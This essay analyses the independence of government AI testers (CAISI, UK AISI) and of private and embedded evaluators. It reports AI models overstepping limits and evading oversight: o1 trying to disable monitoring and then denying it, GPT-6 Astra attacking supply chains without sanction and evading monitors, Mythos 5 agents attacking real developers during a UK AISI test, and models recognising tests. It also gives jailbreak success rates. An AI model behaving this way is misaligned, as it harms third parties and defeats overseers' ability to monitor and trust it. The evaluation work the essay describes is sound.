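In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Under the plan, one of the officials who had stopped CAISI's reports would directly supervise some of its leaders.

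Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the technology industry. ABC News reported that others argued working closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. A tester whose superior sits in the White House can warn the president faster, but the people who would have to deal with the political consequences also see the warning first.

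We can learn much less from the second renaming, which added "Super Intelligence" to the centre's title. Trump had ordered the new wording across the government, and in October the State Department applied it to emails, speeches and job titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). NIST now lists almost the same tasks for the centre as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change shows that the president can choose a scientific body's vocabulary, but there is no sign that it changed any test.

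### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The White House finished its framework for the voluntary reviews at the end of July 2026 and went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the document (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either the abilities or the risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, which involves several agencies, companies must limit their own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. The exclusion of open models could reflect lobbying. Nvidia had staff at the 4 August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for open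 models and met Trump the week before. But a voluntary American review could do little about Chinese companies' open models anyway.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, and that this administration has a record of favouring some companies and retaliating against others. Critics of regulation also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the secrecy went against the rule of law.

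On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold everything it had found: 30 records, or 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
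- A draft of the executive order, also seven pages, is the only record that the government linked to its legal authority for the framework. It cites confidentiality here too.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government says that it drew the names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

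The government may have a good case for hiding the customer lists, which a hostile state could use to pick targets. Its case for hiding all seven pages of the framework looks weaker. Officials had already discussed the document with companies, and rules about who makes the final decision or how a company can appeal would do little to help anyone build a weapon. The government said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on that claim.

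Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike. If one developer waits 30 days and another waits five, the difference may be due to how dangerous their models are or to their chief executives' friendships.

### When the same government tests models and stops their release

Politics had already influenced how long a review could last. An earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it as a threat to innovation. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped delay the order and dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days. A two-month test no longer fits before a launch, even if CAISI's scientists think it is needed.

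Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also take a model off the market. On 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic and used export-control law to make it cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees, according to RUSI. Anthropic complied by shutting out every customer. Lutnick lifted the ban after nearly three weeks and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns, NDTV reported.

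Accounts of the reason differ. RUSI and the Brennan Center describe a dispute about a flaw in the safeguards that another company had apparently reported and that foreign adversaries might exploit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) cites a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Both accounts could be true, but the government published no test results that would let outsiders judge either.

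Many people suspected that the Pentagon quarrel had played a part. A White House official called it "completely unrelated" and said, "We never wanted this to happen", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, because it had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios. This supports the official's account, since OpenAI had no quarrel with the Pentagon. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic ban. That cooperation may explain the milder treatment, but favouritism towards a friendlier company could also explain it.

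The Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued the directive, and the department's teams led the technical talks with Anthropic. The NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). CAISI was not the main decision-maker, but it belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau and answers to the same secretary, so a company can reasonably assume that information given to one may reach the other.

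The power to stop a release can distort tests in several ways. A company has less reason to volunteer a worrying result if doing so could cost it three weeks of sales. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. A tester who is only 60 per cent sure of a flaw may keep quiet because a mistake would have such large consequences. Officials who have already decided to block or allow a model have a reason to look for a test result that supports their decision.

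It can still be right for a government to act on its tests despite these problems, since a tester whose findings never affected a launch would be neutral but not very useful. However, the problems make it important to record the result before anyone decides what to do about it. In June 2026, the public saw the decision but not the test result.

RUSI points to capture in the opposite direction, in which the government pressures the companies. A company that negotiates alone, soon after the Pentagon has called it a supply chain risk, has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. It may also hope to become a trusted partner and win government contracts. Such a company might accept an unfair test without complaint, so its silence would not show that the test was fair.

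### Are CAISI's reports on Chinese models biased?

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best place to look for national bias, because they are public and compare the two countries' models directly. On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Some of the benchmarks were public and some private.

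The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results on security:

- An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them.
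- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

Ticong (2025) recounts in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Lutnick used the report to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political attack and pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models.

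Hartford's point is fair, but the report's security results concern weak safeguards, which do not require a backdoor. Other technical objections are stronger. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. Most of the American models were closed, so their developers could add protections that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI also counted only one government's propaganda. A Chinese institute could run the same kind of test with a list of misleading American narratives and would probably find that American models did worse.

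CAISI's defenders have reasonable answers to some of this. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training models on them. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open, so the comparison was not entirely between closed and open models. Businesses do run downloaded models without extra protection, and they need to know how such models behave. A gap of 94 to 8 is too large to explain by a slightly unfair choice of questions. The propaganda test is harder to defend as neutral measurement, but it followed official policy, an explicit instruction in the AI Action Plan for CAISI to check Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points.

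NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put a newer model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI compared the combined benchmark scores of the best American and Chinese models over time. Such a result depends heavily on the choice of tests. If a model were four months behind in mathematics, six in software and fourteen in hacking, the simple average would be eight months. Leaving out hacking would lower the average to five without changing any score.

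Other estimates of the gap are smaller than CAISI's. UK AISI's tests put V4 Pro four to seven months behind, and Khanna's letter mentions experts who estimate three to six months. National bias could produce a difference in this direction. But the British figure covers only hacking, and Khanna was writing about Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The difference is small enough that the choice of tests could explain it, so it doesn't show that CAISI slanted its results.

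CAISI's choice of what to publish looks more one-sided. After the June halt, it still released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI appears to have published no comparable report on an American model since its 2025 renaming, so someone who read only its published evaluations would conclude that dangerous models come from China.

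Some of this imbalance has innocent explanations. CAISI can download a Chinese model without signing anything, while its agreements with American companies may limit what it can publish. The British institute's signature on the Kimi report also makes that result harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on censorship and propaganda, despite the Action Plan. This change runs against the suspicion of bias, because a centre that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have kept those findings. The administration has not publicly explained the omission, which could reflect diplomacy, a shortage of staff or doubts about the method. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

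### Britain's change from safety to security

British ministers have also changed their institute's name and remit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said a new team would work with the Home Office on the use of AI for crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

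Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are largely true of its best-known tests. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the government for explicitly removing bias from its own institute's scope. An AI system that rejects qualified job applicants because of their names harms people without threatening national security, and the government's institute no longer had a clear instruction to study such harms.

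The timing invited suspicion. A few days earlier, at a summit in Paris, American vice-president JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation of AI, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, or may have thought that a small institute should concentrate on the most serious dangers. No public document establishes his motive.

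A minister made the decision without needing a vote in Parliament, because the institute is part of a department. The same was true in July 2026, when the government moved it to the Cabinet Office. British ministers could therefore do nearly everything that American officials have done to CAISI. So far, at least in public, they haven't dismissed a director over a former employer or ordered a general halt to publication, and the institute published an unflattering study of Mythos 5 in October 2026. Custom protects the institute, and perhaps ministers also fear the political consequences of damaging a body they like to boast about.

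Changing a remit is also much harder to detect than suppressing a report, because if an institute never runs a test for bias, there is no report to leak. By contrast, the American order to stop publishing leaked within days.

### When secrecy is justified

Governments have a strong reason to keep some findings secret. A report listing the prompts that got a model to help with a dangerous virus would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. Attackers can learn from even a short summary which product to try. Mythos-class models can find flaws in software that banks and hospitals use, and those organisations need time to repair the flaws before they become public.

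This argument best supports a delay, or the removal of dangerous details. Testers can often publicly report that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it, as the British and American institutes did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They can also wait until the developer has fixed the problem. A complete, indefinite halt needs a stronger justification, and the administration has not given one in public.

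CAISI also went on publishing about open Chinese models for a while after it had stopped reporting on closed American ones, which is a little odd if security was its only concern. When testers find a flaw in a closed model, the company can fix it for every user, so a later report does little harm. But nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so a report that its safeguards do not work may help criminals for years. Officials could answer that they can warn an American company privately, while a public warning is the only way to protect the users of an open model. That is a sensible policy, but it also spares American companies embarrassment.

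Someone other than the officials who would be embarrassed could check such decisions. Members of Congress with security clearances, or an inspector general (who audits a department from within), could read the unpublished reports and then say, without revealing the contents, whether the reasons for secrecy were genuine. Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September 2026 giving the reasons for the halt, but none appears to be public.

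## Do government evaluators report what companies would rather not hear?

People outside government can't read the unpublished reports, but they can compare the published ones with what the companies wrote about the same models. Five evaluations of American models allow this comparison, two from 2024 and three from 2026. UK AISI took part in all five, and its American counterpart took part in at least three.

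It isn't always obvious which findings a company would rather not hear. No developer wants to read that its safeguards fail, but a developer might welcome a finding that its model is very good at hacking, because it may be telling customers the same thing.

### Weak safeguards and bad behaviour

The November 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet contains some blunt criticism. British testers used a jailbreak they had developed for the previous version, unchanged, on the new one. The model complied with 78 per cent of the harmful requests in a public test set at the first try, and 98 per cent within five tries. A second attack, on the model working as an agent, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13 to 84 per cent. The British testers concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

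Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives a milder impression. The company's staff tested the model in 14 policy areas and six languages, and found overall rates of harm slightly lower than the previous version's. They acknowledged that the model struggled with requests framed as fiction or role-play. They also reported that it correctly refused 89 per cent of toxic requests, down from 96 per cent, though it wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic mentioned that the two institutes had tested the model, but gave none of their results.

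The two documents don't contradict each other. Anthropic compared the new version with the old one, and the British jailbreak also worked less often on the new version. Its first-try success rate was 78 per cent, compared with 99 per cent on the old version, for which the testers had designed it. But someone who read only Anthropic's account would not have learned that a known attack usually worked. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before the launch and went ahead. Both institutes added that their results were consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems, which was fair to Anthropic and also softened the criticism.

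In spring 2026 the British testers found a similar weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and this time the developer published it. In six hours of expert work, they developed a universal jailbreak that made the model break OpenAI's rules on every malicious hacking request the company had supplied for the test. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave the institute for a second check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

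OpenAI wrote in the same system card that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from separate campaigns by other outside experts. It did not say whether the safeguards also blocked the British jailbreak. OpenAI had responded to the serious fault the institute found, but the model went on sale before the institute could confirm the fix.

On 28 September 2026, about four weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own products. The finding fits OpenAI's own warnings about Astra. The timing is more telling, because the White House's request to keep new models from the institute had become public only four days earlier. UK AISI published even though fear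 of losing access would have been a good reason to wait a few weeks.

### How well models can hack

Government and company results differ most clearly on o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. American government testers gave it 40 public hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. It solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that o1 solved 13 per cent of professional-level exercises, with 12 attempts at each, and rates the model's cyber risk as "low".

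The exercises were different, so the gap between 45 and 13 means little by itself. The more interesting difference is that the American testers found o1 better than every older model they compared it with, including its predecessor, o1-preview, while OpenAI found it about the same as o1-preview or worse.

The British testers' results were closer to OpenAI's, which makes this weaker evidence that a public body caught something the company had missed or played down. On their easier exercises, o1 solved 79 per cent and the best older model 90 per cent. On a harder group both solved 46 per cent, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The two governments' results therefore differed from each other about as much as either differed from the company's. Both governments had also received an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools, which may have lowered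 its scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary of the same tests, gives o1's score on the harder group as 36 per cent, so one of the two figures is presumably a mistake. With this much noise, a gap between a company's figure and a government's is weak evidence of bias on either side.

Two private evaluators reported more uncomfortable findings about o1 than either government did. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, told the model to pursue a goal and made it appear that people were monitoring it and would shut it down. In 5 per cent of cases, o1 tried to switch off the monitoring. When Apollo later asked about its misbehaviour in these tests, o1 nearly always denied it or made up an explanation. METR found that o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task, and thought this was probably an underestimate because around 70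 per cent of the model's failures looked spurious. OpenAI published both sets of findings but left out the two governments' results, which appeared 13 days after the release. The governments' tests had not covered deception or safeguards.

Anthropic itself advertised the danger of Claude Mythos Preview, saying when it announced the model on 7 April 2026 that it was too powerful for general release. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* within about a week. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. Neither simulated network had active defenders, so the institute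 could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

Commentators drew different conclusions from this. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the evaluation supported Anthropic's claims, while Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was the threat that Anthropic described. The evaluation offers support for both readings. The unwelcome news for Anthropic would have been that its model was less impressive than advertised, and the institute came closest to that in its caution about defended networks. The model had also failed the second simulation, but Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3.

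GPT-5.5 allows the fullest comparison, because OpenAI, two governments and a private company all tested its hacking ability. OpenAI reported that the model passed 14 of 15 network scenarios, counting at least one success in 16 tries as a pass. In UK AISI's tests, the model completed the 32-step simulation in only one of ten attempts, which would still be a pass under OpenAI's rule. Irregular, a security company that works with the leading developers, found that the model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 26 per cent.

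Everyone who tested GPT-5.5 found it stronger than its predecessors. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "High" but not "Critical", because it had not produced a complete working attack on well-protected real software. In its document, OpenAI describes CAISI's results without giving figures. The model did better than earlier GPT models on some tests, and experts who probed it saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI appears to have published no report of its own on the model, so the public depends on OpenAI's two paragraphs on hacking and biology to learn what CAISI found.

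| Model | Government result | Developer's result | Private evaluator | When published | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Known jailbreak worked on 78% of requests at first try | Harm rates slightly better than previous version's | METR tested it; Anthropic gave no result | 4 weeks after release | Compatible, but very different emphasis |
| o1 | US: better than older models at hacking. UK: level or worse | Level with o1-preview or worse; risk "low" | METR: similar to people with two hours. Apollo: some attempts to disable monitoring | 13 days after release | UK yes, US no |
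| Mythos Preview | 73% on expert exercises; 3 of 10 full network takeovers | Exceptional at finding flaws, in Willison's summary | – | Within about a week of announcement | Yes, with doubts about defended networks |
| GPT-5.5, hacking | UK: 1 of 10 full takeovers. CAISI: better than earlier GPT models | 14 of 15 scenarios; "High", not "Critical" | Irregular: 7 of 11 long scenarios | In OpenAI's system card | Yes |
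| GPT-5.5, safeguards | Universal jailbreak in six hours; repair unverified | Final version blocked serious jailbreaks from other campaigns | Outside experts' jailbreaks blocked, according to OpenAI | In OpenAI's system card | Unresolved |
| GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned attacks in simulation than earlier OpenAI models | Harder to monitor, more prone to evade monitoring | – | About 4 weeks after release | Broadly yes |

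UK AISI does report things that companies would rather not hear, and it has done so about both Anthropic and OpenAI. The public could not read any of these results before the developer announced the model. The developer had usually seen them earlier, and they may do the most good at that stage. OpenAI has written that its voluntary work with CAISI and UK AISI produced "real-world security improvements in practice".

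### What agreement is worth

When a government and a company agree, both may be right, or they may have used similar tests that miss the same problems. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The field is small, and its members borrow from each other. Hacking exercises that involve finding a hidden password are standard everywhere. The American testers took their 2024 biology and hacking exercises from public sets built by academics and other researchers. UK AISI relied partly on METR's figures to estimate how long some tasks take a person. It also studied the effect of larger testing budgets with Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI too. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the British test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Sharing is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes each new confirmation weaker evidence because the tests are less independent.

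Most testers have limited budgets, which can lead them to underestimate what a model can do. A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and testers cap the number it can use because tokens cost money. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a network simulation, and the model's performance was still improving at the cap. Suppose a model could take over a network in eight of ten attempts with no cap, but in only three with one. If a company and a government body both tested it with that cap, they would agree on a figure that was far too low. In July 2026 the institute published research showing that higher caps change both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress.

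Another shared problem is that models may recognise a test. Apollo found that GPT-5.5's output mentioned a possible test in 22 per cent of samples, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for early versions of two predecessors. If models behave better when they suspect a test, all evaluators will get results that are too reassuring, whoever pays them.

The main evidence that both sides are right comes from tests that different groups built separately. OpenAI, UK AISI and Irregular each tested GPT-5.5 on their own network scenarios, and all found it better than GPT-5.4. In 2024 UK AISI also checked whether Claude did better on public exercises, whose answers it might have seen in training, than on private ones. It did slightly better on the public ones, but not by enough to change UK AISI's conclusions.

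Agreement that a new model is stronger than the last one therefore deserves a good deal of trust, but agreement about how dangerous it would be in the world deserves less. UK AISI's simulations had no defensive software. OpenAI's tests were more realistic in this respect, because at least one scenario required the model to get past a network's detection rules, and another test used real, widely used software.

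### Results without a verdict

Company reports usually end with a judgment about the model's release. OpenAI rated o1's hacking risk as low, and Anthropic decided that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need the stricter safeguards it reserves for more dangerous models. The government reports contain no such judgment, and both joint reports from 2024 open with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or suitable for release.

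Ilott and Leung wrote in the institute's first annual review, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." They added that companies are ultimately responsible for their models' safety. The institute also cannot require a developer to change anything.

There are good reasons for this restraint. The tests cover only a few dangers, and people would read too much into a government certificate. But it also means that the institute never publicly disagrees with the claim that matters most to a company, that its model is safe enough to sell. UK AISI's testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and could not check the repair, but we don't know whether they thought OpenAI should have waited.

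### How much stays unpublished

UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025. Only three posts in its own list up to that December have a title or summary that names the Western models it tested. They cover five models (o1 and four versions of Claude). The count is rough because it omits research papers that mention models only in the text. But it fits the institute's statement in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies".

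The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the trends report as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. The report covers the general direction of progress, so it doesn't embarrass any particular company.

The institute named models more often in 2026. Between January and October, four posts named Western models in their titles or summaries: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. There appears to be no public total of the models it tested in that period, so outsiders can't calculate what share it reported on.

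Up to the end of October 2026, no title or summary in the list names a Google model, although Ilott and Leung named Google DeepMind among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. The reason is unclear. Google's models may have produced less remarkable results, or the company may have agreed different terms, and some findings may be inside longer papers. Readers therefore have much less information about what British testers think of Gemini than about what they think of Claude.

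The institute has also withheld results on whole subjects. In both joint reports from 2024, the American testers published their biology results but the British testers did not. The reports give no reason, though security is a more likely reason than companies' intellectual property. For o1, withholding the results did not obviously help OpenAI. The company itself rated the model's chemical and biological risk as medium, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That rating was more worrying than the published American finding that o1 was roughly as good as older models at biology questions.

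A list of published reports cannot show what a body has held back. Two institutes could each test 30 models and publish five reports, three of them critical. If one found serious faults in three models and reported all three, while the other found serious faults in 20 and reported only three, their public lists would look the same. The second institute could even have chosen to publish its three mildest cases.

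### The institute's own failure

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The data came from the exercise in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, and by then the attacks had gone on for up to three days. The institute ended the test within an hour of the alert, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It made the incident public on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

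UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains several admissions about the institute itself:

- The open internet access and the disabled hacking filters were deliberate choices, and common practice among evaluators.
- It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.
- Nobody had told the agents which actions on the internet were off limits.
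- In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. In others, the agent misbehaved even though it had correct instructions.
- No system was watching the agents as they worked. General security monitoring caught the problem afterwards.

The institute may deserve only limited credit for disclosing the incident. Outsiders had already seen some of the agents' actions, and the institute had to contact a software platform and several affected people, so it could hardly have kept the incident secret. It also presented the incident partly as a success, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is generous given that its staff had not been watching for it. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

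But no outsider could have discovered the faulty instructions or the outdated judgment about risk. An institute that cared only about its reputation would have left them out and blamed the models. The institute also published a 35-page technical report and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, though the two organizations were still deciding what it would cover.

The institute resumed at least some testing within two months. Its September results on Astra came from simulations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

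Some of the better evidence that the institute is candid about itself comes from before the incident, when nobody was pressing it. In April it reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of its research, despite precautions against this. It has also corrected its forecasts in public. In November 2025 it estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. It then acknowledged that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

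The institute may yet face a harder test of its candour. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. Since the July incident, the institute has been reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that its staff may have missed. If it finds any from before December 2025, the announcement was wrong, and this time there may be no outside witness to make the institute admit it.

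## Are private auditors under public rules more independent than government testers?

Government testers have conflicts of interest, but so does almost everyone else who could do their job. How much those conflicts should count against UK AISI or CAISI depends partly on who would test the models instead. Leaving aside the companies' own staff, there are four main alternatives:

- private evaluators that the developer pays;
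- private evaluators that the developer invites to test a model but does not pay;
- embedded evaluators, who come from outside but work within the company for weeks or months, with access to some of its staff and internal systems;
- independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that a government has licensed or designated.

Paid, invited and embedded evaluators all need the developer's permission to test its models, as UK AISI does. Licensed assessors barely exist yet, so the argument for them is based mainly on experience in other industries.

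### Evaluators that developers pay or invite

A developer that pays an evaluator can hire a different one next time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed along with the housing market. A market like this can produce lenient ratings even if every analyst is honest, because strict agencies lose customers to lenient ones. UK AISI and CAISI do not face this pressure.

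An evaluator that takes no payment from developers has no fee to lose, but it still depends on them for access. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It has nevertheless criticised Anthropic more directly than UK AISI usually criticises anyone. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and it gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original.

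UK AISI doesn't publish verdicts of this kind, so an evaluator that depends on developers for access, as METR does, can sometimes publish harsher judgments than a government body. But METR is unusually well known, and a developer that dropped it after a bad review would attract attention. A small firm with one large client would find it harder to be so blunt.

Private evaluators also share some of the social ties of government testers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, and who warned of an intellectual monoculture. Moving work from UK AISI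 to a private evaluator would do little to reduce these ties, because both recruit from the same small group of people.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can investigate dangers that arise before a model is finished, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument. Apollo has an interest in it because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is correct.

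The first trials were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

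In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. By October, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

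These fears are reasonable, but the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator might find that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its users. The company would want to keep the method secret, but readers could not judge the finding without knowing roughly what the method is. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any cut affects the report's conclusions. Readers would then at least know when something important was missing.

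On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

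Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics said the evaluators were getting much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

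The rule about conversations could matter more than the missing messages. An evaluator would most want to hear from an employee who is worried about a model but afraid of her manager, and she is unlikely to come forward if the company will know about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

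Embedded evaluators have more access than most government testers and are probably less independent of the company. OpenAI chose them, defined their work and can decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI to stress-test its training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, so Apollo may now have to assess methods it helped improve. UK AISI has the same problem with Google DeepMind.

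In one respect, though, Apollo has been more open than the governments. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, while CAISI's agreements with developers are not public.

### When should the state do the testing itself?

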